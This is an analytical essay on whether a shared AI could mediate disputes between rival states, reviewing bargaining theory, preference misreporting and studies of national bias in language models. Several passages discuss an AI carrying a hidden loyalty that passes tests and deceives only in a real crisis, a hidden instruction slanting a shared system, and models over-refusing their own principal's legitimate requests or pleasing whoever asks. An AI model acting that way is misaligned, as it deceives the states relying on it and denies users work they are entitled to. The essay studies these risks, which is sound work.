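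An AI's honesty looks easier to check than a human mediator's. Kydd (2006) assumes that mediators do not value honesty for its own sake, so the listener has to infer from their interests whether they will tell the truth. With an AI, the listener could test this directly, which nobody could have done with Haig. American and Chinese engineers could give copies of one system a thousand invented crises in which the evidence suggested that the opponent would back down, and count how often it reported the opposite. If it never did, they could be 95% sure that it would do so in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases.

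Work on human mediators gives this idea some support. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that unbiased mediators can be credible when others are likely to expose their lies. They find that mediation in disputes from 1816 to 2001 succeeded more often when the mediator was a democracy and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations. These factors are only indirect signs that lies would be exposed, and democracies differ from other mediators in many ways. Tests on copies would give a state more direct evidence, and after a crisis both sides could replay the conversation to see whether the AI had reported the evidence fairly. But a full replay would reveal each side's secrets to the other unless the designers found a way to hide them.

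These tests have a serious weakness: they might miss a hidden loyalty that acts only in a real crisis. Concern for reputation might not prevent such a deception either. The software has no career to lose, and although the company that makes it could lose years of sales, the company's government might gain more than that from one deception in a crisis over Taiwan.

Copying also creates a danger that human mediators do not pose. A state with its own copy of the AI could rehearse the negotiation ten thousand times and find the wording that moves the AI's proposals furthest in its favour. If only the builder's country had a copy, the other side would bargain at a disadvantage even if the system were honest.

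An AI shared by many states would also repeat its errors across disputes. Suppose twenty pairs of states each use a different human mediator, and each mediator has a 5% chance of secretly favouring one side. On average, one of the twenty will be corrupt. If all twenty pairs use the same AI, with the same 5% chance of a planted loyalty, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all twenty disputes have a corrupt mediator. A discovered fault would discredit the AI in every dispute, whereas Argentina and Chile continued their talks through the Vatican after Haig's failure in 1982.

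Rivals seem to need less trust in an AI than in a human mediator when the task is to follow an agreed rule, since both sides can inspect the rule and test whether the system follows it. They need more when the AI must keep secrets or resist its owner. Whoever controls an AI can rewrite its instructions overnight, which neither Washington nor Tehran could have done to Algeria. When the AI warns one side about the other's resolve, its honesty may matter less than its sources. Kydd points out that some mediating states can form their own estimates using their intelligence services. A shared AI would depend largely on public evidence and on what the disputants chose to give it, and both would have reason to bluff.

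### How mediators use AI now

For now, mediators use AI only to support their work. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which draws on discussions with mediators, officials and technology companies, lists useful jobs for AI, including analysing the causes of a conflict, suggesting inclusive wording, generating options for a settlement and monitoring ceasefires. It leaves building relationships to people, on the view that parties to a conflict rarely simply weigh costs and benefits, and that how a process makes them feel can matter more than the terms under discussion.

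The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* describes examples that practitioners presented at a 2025 forum in Stockholm. The company Hala Systems has used AI to combine satellite images and other data for ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine. In Sudan, more than 6,500 people helped shape a civilian political dialogue through AI-assisted online platforms. In Yemen, language models built for local speech picked up subtleties that general-purpose tools missed. The practitioners were describing their own projects, so their accounts are better evidence of what the tools do than of how much they helped.

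The mediators at the workshop behind Atalan and colleagues' report said their greatest difficulties were scattered information and the number of actors in a conflict. They worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues recommend tests designed for mediation and suggest starting with one narrow tool for simulating scenarios. Like Dialogue Action, they would leave building trust to people.

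In most of these uses, the disputants rely on a human mediator, who relies on the AI. The mediator can correct a bad translation or drop a poor proposal, which keeps the risk low. But if an AI summary leaves out one side's main concern and the mediator doesn't notice, that side may lose out without knowing that an AI was involved.

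## What one AI serving two rivals should aim at

Human mediators can work out what a fair proposal is during the talks. The designers of a shared AI would have to settle much of this in advance, because training a system means choosing what it should aim at. An AI built for one government can aim at what that government wants, but a shared AI has two principals, meaning parties whose interests or instructions it should serve, and they often want opposite things.

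### Adding up two states' interests

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a rule that designers could borrow. The AI would multiply the value each party places on an outcome by a fixed weight for that party, add the results, and choose the policy with the highest expected total. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no change to it could help one party without hurting the other. By Harsanyi's theorem, which is the starting point of *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of this kind when both parties hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to.

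Suppose two rivals share a river and an AI controls the dam between them. Each year it can favour the upstream state, which is worth 10 to that state and 2 to its rival, favour the downstream state, which reverses those payoffs, or compromise, which is worth 7 to each. If the AI weights the two states' payoffs equally, the compromise scores 7 and the other options score 6 each. Once the upstream state's weight passes 62.5%, the AI favours it every year. The two governments would therefore bargain hard over the weights, and the theorem doesn't specify what they should be.

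### When the two sides disagree about the facts

Rivals often hold different beliefs, and a fixed weighting can then leave both worse off by their own estimates. Critch and Russell show this with an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes and still disagrees.

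| The robot's rule | Alice and Bob get, if red | Alice and Bob get, if green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Give it to whoever predicted the colour | 30 and 0 | 0 and 30 | 27 | 27 |

Under the last rule, Alice sees a 90% chance of getting 30 and a 10% chance of getting nothing, which averages 27. Bob makes the same calculation with the colours reversed. Both prefer this bet to an even split.

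No fixed weighting produces the bet. If Alice's weight is *r*, the robot scores 30*r* for giving Alice the cake, 20 for splitting it and 30(1 − *r*) for giving it to Bob. It splits the cake whenever *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it gives everything to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie by colour, one of them, Alice or Bob, expects no more than 20.

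Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must change the parties' weights. After each observation, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened, then rescales the weights to total 100%. Suppose Alice and Bob start at 50/50 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescales to 90/10. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. The AI must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. If the parties always make the same predictions, the weights never change and the policy maximizes Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

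In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves the same result with two nations in mind and compares the machine to a device for settling bets. A policy is not Pareto-optimal if it leaves out a bet that both nations would like to make and the machine could settle.

The bet is better than the even split only in Alice's and Bob's expectations, though. Whatever the colour, the bet yields 30 in total and the even split yields 40. If red and green are equally likely, each side averages 15 from the bet. Alice averages more than 20 only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if the chance of green is, so at least one of them is mistaken. An adviser who suspected that both sides were overconfident could reasonably recommend the even split.

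### Losing influence for a bad forecast

Suppose the upstream state is sure that each year has a 60% chance of being wet, and the downstream state puts it at 40%. The AI starts by giving the two states equal weight, and only three of the next ten years are wet. The upstream state's weight falls to about 16%, and the AI now favours the downstream state every year. The upstream government would have to tell its farmers that they were losing water because its meteorologists had misjudged the rain.

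A government might agree to this if the stakes were small or it was very confident in its forecast, but it is much less likely to agree when the forecast is about its rival's behaviour. If Washington predicted more Chinese naval incursions than Beijing did, Beijing could gain weight in the AI's decisions by holding its ships back until the bet was settled, and Washington could do so by provoking an incident. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals go on acting after they have built the AI, and they leave this problem to future work.

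Beijing also knows its own plans. The theorem assumes that each side has already considered the other's beliefs and still disagrees, which is unrealistic if one side has information that the other lacks. Critch suggests that a state might give up some of its weight in return for such information. If the exchange led both sides to the same beliefs, they would have no disagreement left to bet on.

The side that loses the bet may also want to leave the agreement. Critch and Russell hope that openly treating contracts as bets could make negotiations more successful, provided both parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. In the cake example, Bob gets nothing if the cake is red. If he could get something worth 10 by leaving, he would, and Alice should expect this when she signs.

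A smaller bet could keep both states from leaving. Suppose that a quarter of the cake is worth 10 and three-quarters is worth 25, and that the robot gives three-quarters to whoever predicted the colour. Each side expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from betting the whole cake but more than the 20 from an even split, and the loser has no reason to leave. The two states could also make leaving harder, as the United States did in 1981 when it put Iran's money into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled. But a state that can't leave needs much more trust in the system at the start.

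### What each side gets if talks fail

Pareto-optimality does not determine which weights the AI should start from. Critch points out that serving one nation while ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, and no two nations would agree to it. Each will reject any policy that leaves it with less than it expects to get without an agreement.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the deals that both sides would accept. It subtracts each side's fallback from what that side would get, multiplies the two gains, and picks the deal with the largest product. If both fallbacks in the river dispute are zero, the product is 49 for the compromise and 20 for each of the other options. Nash's rule also has a technical advantage over Harsanyi's sum, because rescaling one side's values doesn't change the choice. If the upstream state doubled all its stated values, an AI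 adding the two sides' values with equal weights would switch from the compromise to favouring that state. Nash's product would double for every option, so the choice would stay the same.

The rule favours the side that would do better if the talks failed. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100, and each values its share in proportion to the share's size. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If the stronger state would get 40 without a deal and the weaker one 10, the deal creates an extra 50. They split that equally and end up with 65 and 35.

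An AI that ignored what each state could get on its own would not necessarily help the weaker one. If the stronger state could get 60 alone, it would refuse an even split, and the weaker state would be left with its fallback of 10. A designer can choose a different rule for dividing the extra benefits, but both states will accept it voluntarily only if each gets at least its fallback.

Nash's rule also rewards a state for improving its fallback. Each extra 20 that a state could get without a deal raises its share of the deal by 10, so it would pay up to 10 for ships or missiles that improved its fallback by 20. If both states did this from equal positions, they would still split the benefits 50/50, and each would have wasted the money. Exaggerating a fallback costs less than improving it, and Critch notes that a party may do so to make the other side offer more weight. In the example, a weaker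 state that convinced the AI that its fallback was 30 instead of 10 would raise its share from 35 to 45.

### Why each side would misreport what it wants

A shared AI would have to learn what the two states want, largely from what they say and do. Suppose it sets the width of a demilitarised zone, from 0 to 100 kilometres, by averaging the widths they request. One state wants 70 and the other 40, so honest requests produce 55. The first state can get 70 by asking for 100. The second can then bring the result down to 50 by asking for 0. Neither can now do better by changing its request, and the AI has learned only which state wants the wider zone.

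A different rule would solve this particular problem. The states could agree in advance on a default of 50, and the AI could choose the middle value of the default and the two requests. With honest requests of 70 and 40, the result is 50, and neither state can move it closer to what it wants by exaggerating. This works because each state has one favourite width and likes other widths less the further they are from it.

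Most disputes involve several linked issues, and the parties' preferences are rarely orderly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about the general case, which *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies to AI. The theorem concerns "straightforward" procedures, in which every party has a strategy that is best for it whatever the others do. If parties may have any preferences at all, a straightforward procedure without chance must either allow only two possible outcomes or let one party choose. Adding chance allows only random mixtures of procedures that each have one of those defects. Two rival states would be unlikely to let one of them choose, and a system limited to two outcomes would be of little use for drafting a treaty.

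In a multi-principal assistance game, an AI tries to help several people but has to infer their preferences from their behaviour. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues study most closely, people first do some work themselves while the AI watches, and the AI then acts to maximise the total benefit to everyone. The researchers wrote a program that finds the most misleading behaviour for one participant, which is to exaggerate how much they like or dislike something. The program ran quickly, although in theory such behaviour might have been hard to compute. In a related paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested one participant with two different partners on a small grid. Honesty was the best strategy with a partner who wanted similar things, but misleading the AI worked better with a partner who wanted something else, as a rival state usually would.

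People have less reason to fake their preferences when their demonstrations affect their own lives, because acting out a false preference then means giving something up. Fickinger and colleagues show that when payoffs are whole numbers no higher than *M*, every procedure becomes straightforward if people care more than *M* times as much about the direct results of their own actions as about what the AI does afterwards. Weaker incentives also help. In a vote among three people over three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically when only the outcome matters. That falls to a ninth when the voter's own choice matters as much as the outcome.

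An AI serving rival states should probably infer their priorities from actions that require sacrifice more than from speeches. A government that says it cares about fish stocks could show it by closing some of its own waters to fishing. But evidence about what each side wants would become less reliable as the AI's decisions became more important, so it would be least reliable for a system that settled territorial disputes.

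An AI could also reward honesty with information. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study firms that compete on price and report private facts to a mediator. If the private fact is a firm's costs, no mediator can get useful reports. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, and a low-cost firm gains the most when they do because it earns more on each sale, so it has the strongest reason to claim high costs. If the private fact is demand, a mediator can sometimes get useful reports. A firm with weak demand gains less from its rivals' high prices, and may admit that its demand is weak in exchange for information about theirs. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below average.

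The same question matters for states, though they are not firms setting prices. A mediator has little to offer if the states with the strongest reason to lie also gain the most from being believed.

### How language models handle conflicting principals

Developers train most language models to serve one user at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models tasks with several users. The models had no separate channels for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's labelled messages into a single user's turn. In one task, the models had to use colleagues' ranks to decide whose instructions to follow, and then carry them out. When instructions conflicted, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model.

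Those models had information on who outranked whom, but two rival states would never accept such a ranking. Yang and colleagues' meeting-scheduling test is a closer comparison because it gave the participants equal weight. GLM-5.3 did best, finding a time that suited everyone in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants shared their full availability and 75.0% when they shared only part. Governments would share less than colleagues arranging a meeting and would have stronger reasons to mislead.

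Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which a model represents one principal against someone else, such as a car buyer who wants to find out the seller's lowest price. Nine of 13 models failed their principal in at most 20% of cases. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests. Li and Shi tried written loyalty rules and further training, but models that gave away less also refused more.

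Li and Shi blame part of the problem on training with human feedback, which teaches models to defer to whoever is speaking. In a shared AI, this could produce different answers for Washington and Beijing, each meant to please the government asking. The governments could check for this by asking the same questions and comparing the replies, at least on matters neither needs to keep secret.

### Mandates that avoid weighing interests

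Designers can avoid many of these problems by giving the AI a narrower job. If it reports only facts, it doesn't need information about what either state wants. For example, it could report to both governments whether a silo is full and leave them to debate what to do.

Even this job involves weighing the two countries' interests when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that wrongly reporting a silo as full does 30 units of harm to China, and wrongly reporting it as empty does 10 to the United States. If the AI counts both harms equally, it should answer "full" only when it is more than 75% sure. If it counts harm to China a third as much, the threshold drops to 50%. The threshold therefore depends on how much weight each country's interests get. The governments could negotiate it once, before either knows which silos will be in dispute, or have the AI report only a probability. The AI would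 then not have to weigh their interests, but the governments would still have to decide what a 60% chance meant under the treaty.

The AI could also follow a treaty that both states have already signed. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article by legal researchers, proposes AI agents that obey their own state except where an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might violate, consider the plausible readings of each, and consult other legal sources or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear. It would refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. Because both states had agreed to the treaty, it could serve as a minimum standard for both without either having to accept the other's values.

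The article describes a separate agent for each state and acknowledges that these agents might interpret the same treaty in opposite ways. Models trained to please their users could favour readings that suit their own government, and their written reasoning may not show how they reached an answer. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but did not apply the method. AI still performs well enough to make the idea plausible. In a 2025 international law competition, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior marks, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation and clarity.

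A single AI interpreting the treaty for both states would prevent contradictory readings, but it would come close to being an arbiter. Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they can't agree on it, and whoever interprets that term later decides the question they avoided. The AI's mandate is safer for numerical terms, such as a limit on missiles, than for words like "defensive" or "proportionate". The article suggests that the parties could test the agents on many cases until both found the interpretations acceptable. That would also show them which clauses they still disagreed about.

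Another option is to let the AI propose anything but have a proposal take effect only if both states accept it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. After some pairs had reached a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised version. If either side refused, the original deal stood. Both sides accepted the new version 87% of the time, and people in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people whose first deal was final. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had not thought to include.

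People have less reason to hide information once they have a deal. A buyer who needs the address for a product launch will conceal the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. Similarly, two states could sign a treaty without the AI and then ask it for improvements. They would not have to agree on weights or reveal their reservation points, and the signed treaty would be the fallback for both.

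The experiment was much easier than diplomacy. Yang and Nyarko told the participants that they weren't competing for the bonus payments and should think only about their own benefits, though a higher price still helped the seller at the buyer's expense. A state may also mind how much its rival gains. States also negotiate repeatedly, so what a government admits after one treaty could be used against it before the next. Earlier software with a similar purpose did much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Yang and Nyarko think this was partly because people using the older systems had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

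Requiring consent also protects whichever side prefers the status quo. A state that gained from an unfair treaty can reject every proposal to change it. The rule would be useless for verification, since a government caught hiding missiles would refuse to accept the finding. Before the first inspection, both states would need to agree on what evidence a shared verifier could use and on its threshold for finding a violation. After that, neither could have a veto over what it reported.

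## How far language models lean towards particular countries

A negotiated threshold for classifying a missile silo as full protects neither state if the model is more likely to classify a silo as full when the same image is attributed to one of them. That would be national bias, even if nobody intended it. Researchers have found national bias in many models, but they disagree about which countries it favors, partly because it is hard to measure.

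### Separating conviction from agreement

Asking a model whether it agrees with a claim may not show which country it leans towards, because some models agree with most of what users put to them. For example, a model might agree that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it, which looks like a pro-American answer. But the same model might also agree that the commitment would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it.

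In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked every question in both directions to separate a model's bias from its habit of agreeing. They scored each answer from −2 (strongly pro-China) to +2 (strongly pro-US). A model that agrees with both a pro-US claim about Taiwan and the opposite pro-China claim gets +1 and −1, which average to zero. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second gets +1 both times. The average is the model's net bias. Half the difference between the two scores, which the researchers call "swing", measures the habit of agreeing.

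The French model Mistral Small agreed more than any other model in the study, yet its net bias was only +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3.6 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same swing as Mistral but a net bias of −0.73. However, if a model agrees more readily with claims on certain subjects, even when the claims are reversed, that can still look like conviction under this method.

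### Eleven models on seven disputes

Guey and colleagues tested five Chinese models, five American ones and Mistral on seven topics in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 responses. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, with scores that averaged −0.75 and ranged from −1.19 for DeepSeek to −0.35 for GLM. The American models averaged +0.12, with Google's Gemini at −0.28 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at +0.52. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only four models had a statistically significant lean, all of them Chinese.

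The averages hide large differences between topics:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar dominance and the BRICS countries | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
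| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

The American models look nearly neutral overall because their pro-American answers on Taiwan and technology offset their pro-Chinese answers on the dollar and trade. That overall balance would do little to reassure China if it and the United States wanted to use such a system in a dispute over Taiwan.

Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models shifted towards China when questioned in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. The same questions in Portuguese produced a shift of only 0.12, so most of the effect seems specific to Mandarin. American and Chinese officials who put the same question to the same system, each in their own language, could therefore get different answers.

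The study has two important limits. It covers one model for most of the companies, so it can't separate the effect of a company's nationality from the effects of its choices. It also scores both refusals and balanced answers as zero, and ByteDance's model was neutral or refused 58% of the time.

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Chinese and English. Ko reports language bias in 15 of them, but in the paper's own results only 12 passed different questions in the two languages. The other three passed the same questions in both languages but did not pass all ten, and two of them passed none. With so few questions, only one model's difference was statistically significant. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, the opposite of the pattern Guey and colleagues found.

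Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, a scoring rule that China's government would reject. Chinese officials might prefer the study by Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but US officials might doubt that study.

### How state media gets into the answers

Language models probably favour China more when prompted in Mandarin partly because of the Chinese text they learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*.

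In one study, researchers searched a public collection of training text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web. In a second study, researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly. The companies had therefore probably trained on this material, though neither study shows that it changed the views the models express.

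The third study tests whether training text causes a model to lean towards a country. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary web pages. Nearly 80% of the time, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The copies differed only in their training text, so the text caused the difference. The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before and companies mix state media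 with far more text from other sources.

The fourth and fifth studies changed only the language of the question. In the fourth, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. 75% of the time, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government. On other subjects, they chose that answer about half the time. The fifth study found a similar pattern with real users' questions. Language clearly caused these differences, but state media may not be the whole reason, since people writing freely in Chinese may also view China more favourably than people writing in English.

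The sixth study is correlational and covers 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results.

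State media is a small part of English training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in collections that developers use for training. These articles made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur ones. Within English state media, the share from outlets whose governments control the content rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, which left government-controlled outlets with a larger share of what remained.

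Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning is the main source of the lean. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small open-weight models before and after fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions about which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before fine-tuning, but favoured it afterwards at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, while three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven models, a split this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. The models may also have leanings before fine-tuning that multiple-choice questions do not reveal.

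Both explanations can be right. In the Llama experiment, the effect of scripted news persisted after ordinary English fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning accounts for most of the lean, the problem is easier to manage, because two governments could supervise or redo that stage much more cheaply than pretraining.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half pro-Ukrainian and half pro-Russian. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 answers. Chupilkin subtracted the models' agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their agreement with the pro-Russian ones, for a score between −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) and +100 (fully pro-Russian).

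The answers favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, but by very different amounts. The scores, where more negative means more favourable to Ukraine, were −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Moscow could object to the answers in every language, and Kyiv could object that they favour Ukraine much less in Russian than in Ukrainian.

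Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The link with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages may have entered the training text, but did not trace any of them there. Some of the variation could instead come from differences in language ability, since a model that is weak in Sango may give less decided answers on every topic.

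### When the developer's country is a poor guide

The results on US-China disputes suggest that Chinese models favour China and American ones are roughly balanced, but other tasks give different results. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin had four models score plans for a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, and changed only the name of the government backing them. GPT-5 gave the plans an average of 81 out of 100 with American backing and 67 with Chinese backing. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave 85 in both cases, but when Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, its scores fell to 75 with American backing and 62 with Chinese backing.

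*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 American and 12 Chinese models responded to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. When a request would weaken somebody, models from both countries refused slightly less often if the target was on the American side. Refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and the developer's country made no detectable difference to this bias.

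*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on a task closer to what a treaty verifier would do. It gave them descriptions of possible violations of international law, then swapped the two countries and compared the answers. Some difference is normal even when the countries are imaginary, so it used fictional and friendly pairs as a baseline. On a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, every model scored between 0.5 and 2.1 points higher for real rivals than for the baseline pairs. In some models, much of the difference came from refusing to analyse the case, or disputing its premise, for only one of the two countries.

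A model can lean towards one country when it discusses Taiwan and towards another when it scores a policy. Rival governments would learn more about a system's leanings by testing it on the task they plan to use it for than by knowing who built it.

### What neutrality could mean

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking a position, since even silence can help one side, and that developers should aim for approximate neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures and aims from neutral effects and thought neutral effects impossible. For example, a finding that Chinese missile silos are full would help Washington even if the system had reached it fairly. States can reasonably demand an even-handed procedure, but they could judge it by at least three standards: equal distance from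 both governments, the same answer in every language, and accuracy.

Crimea and an American spy plane show how these standards differ. Russia controls Crimea, but Ukraine's internationally recognised borders include it. In English, Russian state media have written that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media have written that Russia "annexed" it. In the spy plane case, a government denied a fact. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the US government maintained that it was a weather plane that had strayed off course, until the Soviet government revealed that it had captured the pilot.

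Keeping an equal distance from both sides works tolerably for Crimea if the model reports both claims and endorses neither, although Kyiv would object to seeing its legal borders treated as one of two opinions. It fails for the spy plane, because the midpoint, that the aircraft might have been spying, was still wrong, and Washington could have moved it further from the truth by denying more. Guey and colleagues' method has the same problem. When they used it to ask whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming, models that firmly gave the correct answer scored +2, which the method treats as maximum bias.

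Checking that a model gives the same answer in every language is easier than checking that the answer is accurate, and both governments need the same answer if they are to rely on the same finding. But a consistent answer can be false, as it would be if a model told both American and Soviet readers that the U-2 spy plane was a weather plane. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and supplied articles from state media. Answers were more consistent across languages, but less accurate, when the articles came from all the claimants than when they came from one country. However, the study measured accuracy against Wikipedia, which a claimant might not accept.

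Judging answers by their accuracy works for the U-2 case, even though one government would have rejected the accurate answer. For Crimea, the facts can establish who controls the territory and which borders other states recognise, but not who ought to have it.

Accuracy can also conflict with equal treatment. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) defines bias as distance from a country's actual record, such as its votes in the UN Security Council. By that standard, four models, one of them Chinese, leaned against China and Russia. In one test, the researchers falsely told the models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked who had cast it. The models disproportionately picked Russia. Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member, so the guess was reasonable, though unfair.

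The same problem arises with the silos. Suppose an unclear picture is twice as likely to look the way it does if the silo is full as if it is empty. If 90% of American silos and 50% of Chinese ones hold missiles, the model should put the chance that the silo is full at 95% for an American silo and 67% for a Chinese one. With a threshold of 75%, the model would label the same picture "full" if the silo were American and "cannot tell" if it were Chinese. Both estimates would be accurate, but a test that swapped the countries would record a bias. The governments could avoid this by having the model report only how strongly the picture points to "full", which here is two to one.

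A fourth standard may help with questions that have no factual answer. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) calls an answer neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side approves. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) turns this definition into a benchmark. The standard suits the question of who should have Crimea, but it suits factual questions less well, because a government that was lying about a spy plane would disapprove of a true answer.

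A shared AI probably needs different standards for different questions. On checkable facts, it should give the same accurate answer in both languages. In disputes about rights, it should only set out both positions.

### Whether developers can remove the bias

Asking a model to be fair does little to change which country it favours. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models rival accounts of historical events and asked which was correct. On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. When told to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, it chose the American account 83% of the time, which was one more answer out of 42. The other models changed by a few answers at most, in no consistent direction.

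Asking for bias had a much larger effect than asking for fairness. When told in its instructions that it was a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. One sentence hidden in a host's instructions could therefore slant a shared AI more than a visible request for fairness could correct it.

Letting models reason before they answer may reduce the effect of language. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the large differences between languages that Western models showed in simulated confrontations. Both Martorell and colleagues and Abboud and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, so their results may not hold for models that use it. But asking DeepSeek to justify its scores brought out its penalty for Chinese backing.

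A more direct method changes the model's internal activity while it writes. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) identifies patterns of activity associated with political stances, aligns them across languages, and adjusts them to make the answers more balanced. The method targets left-right bias, so it would need adapting for disputes between countries. It also requires access to the model's internals.

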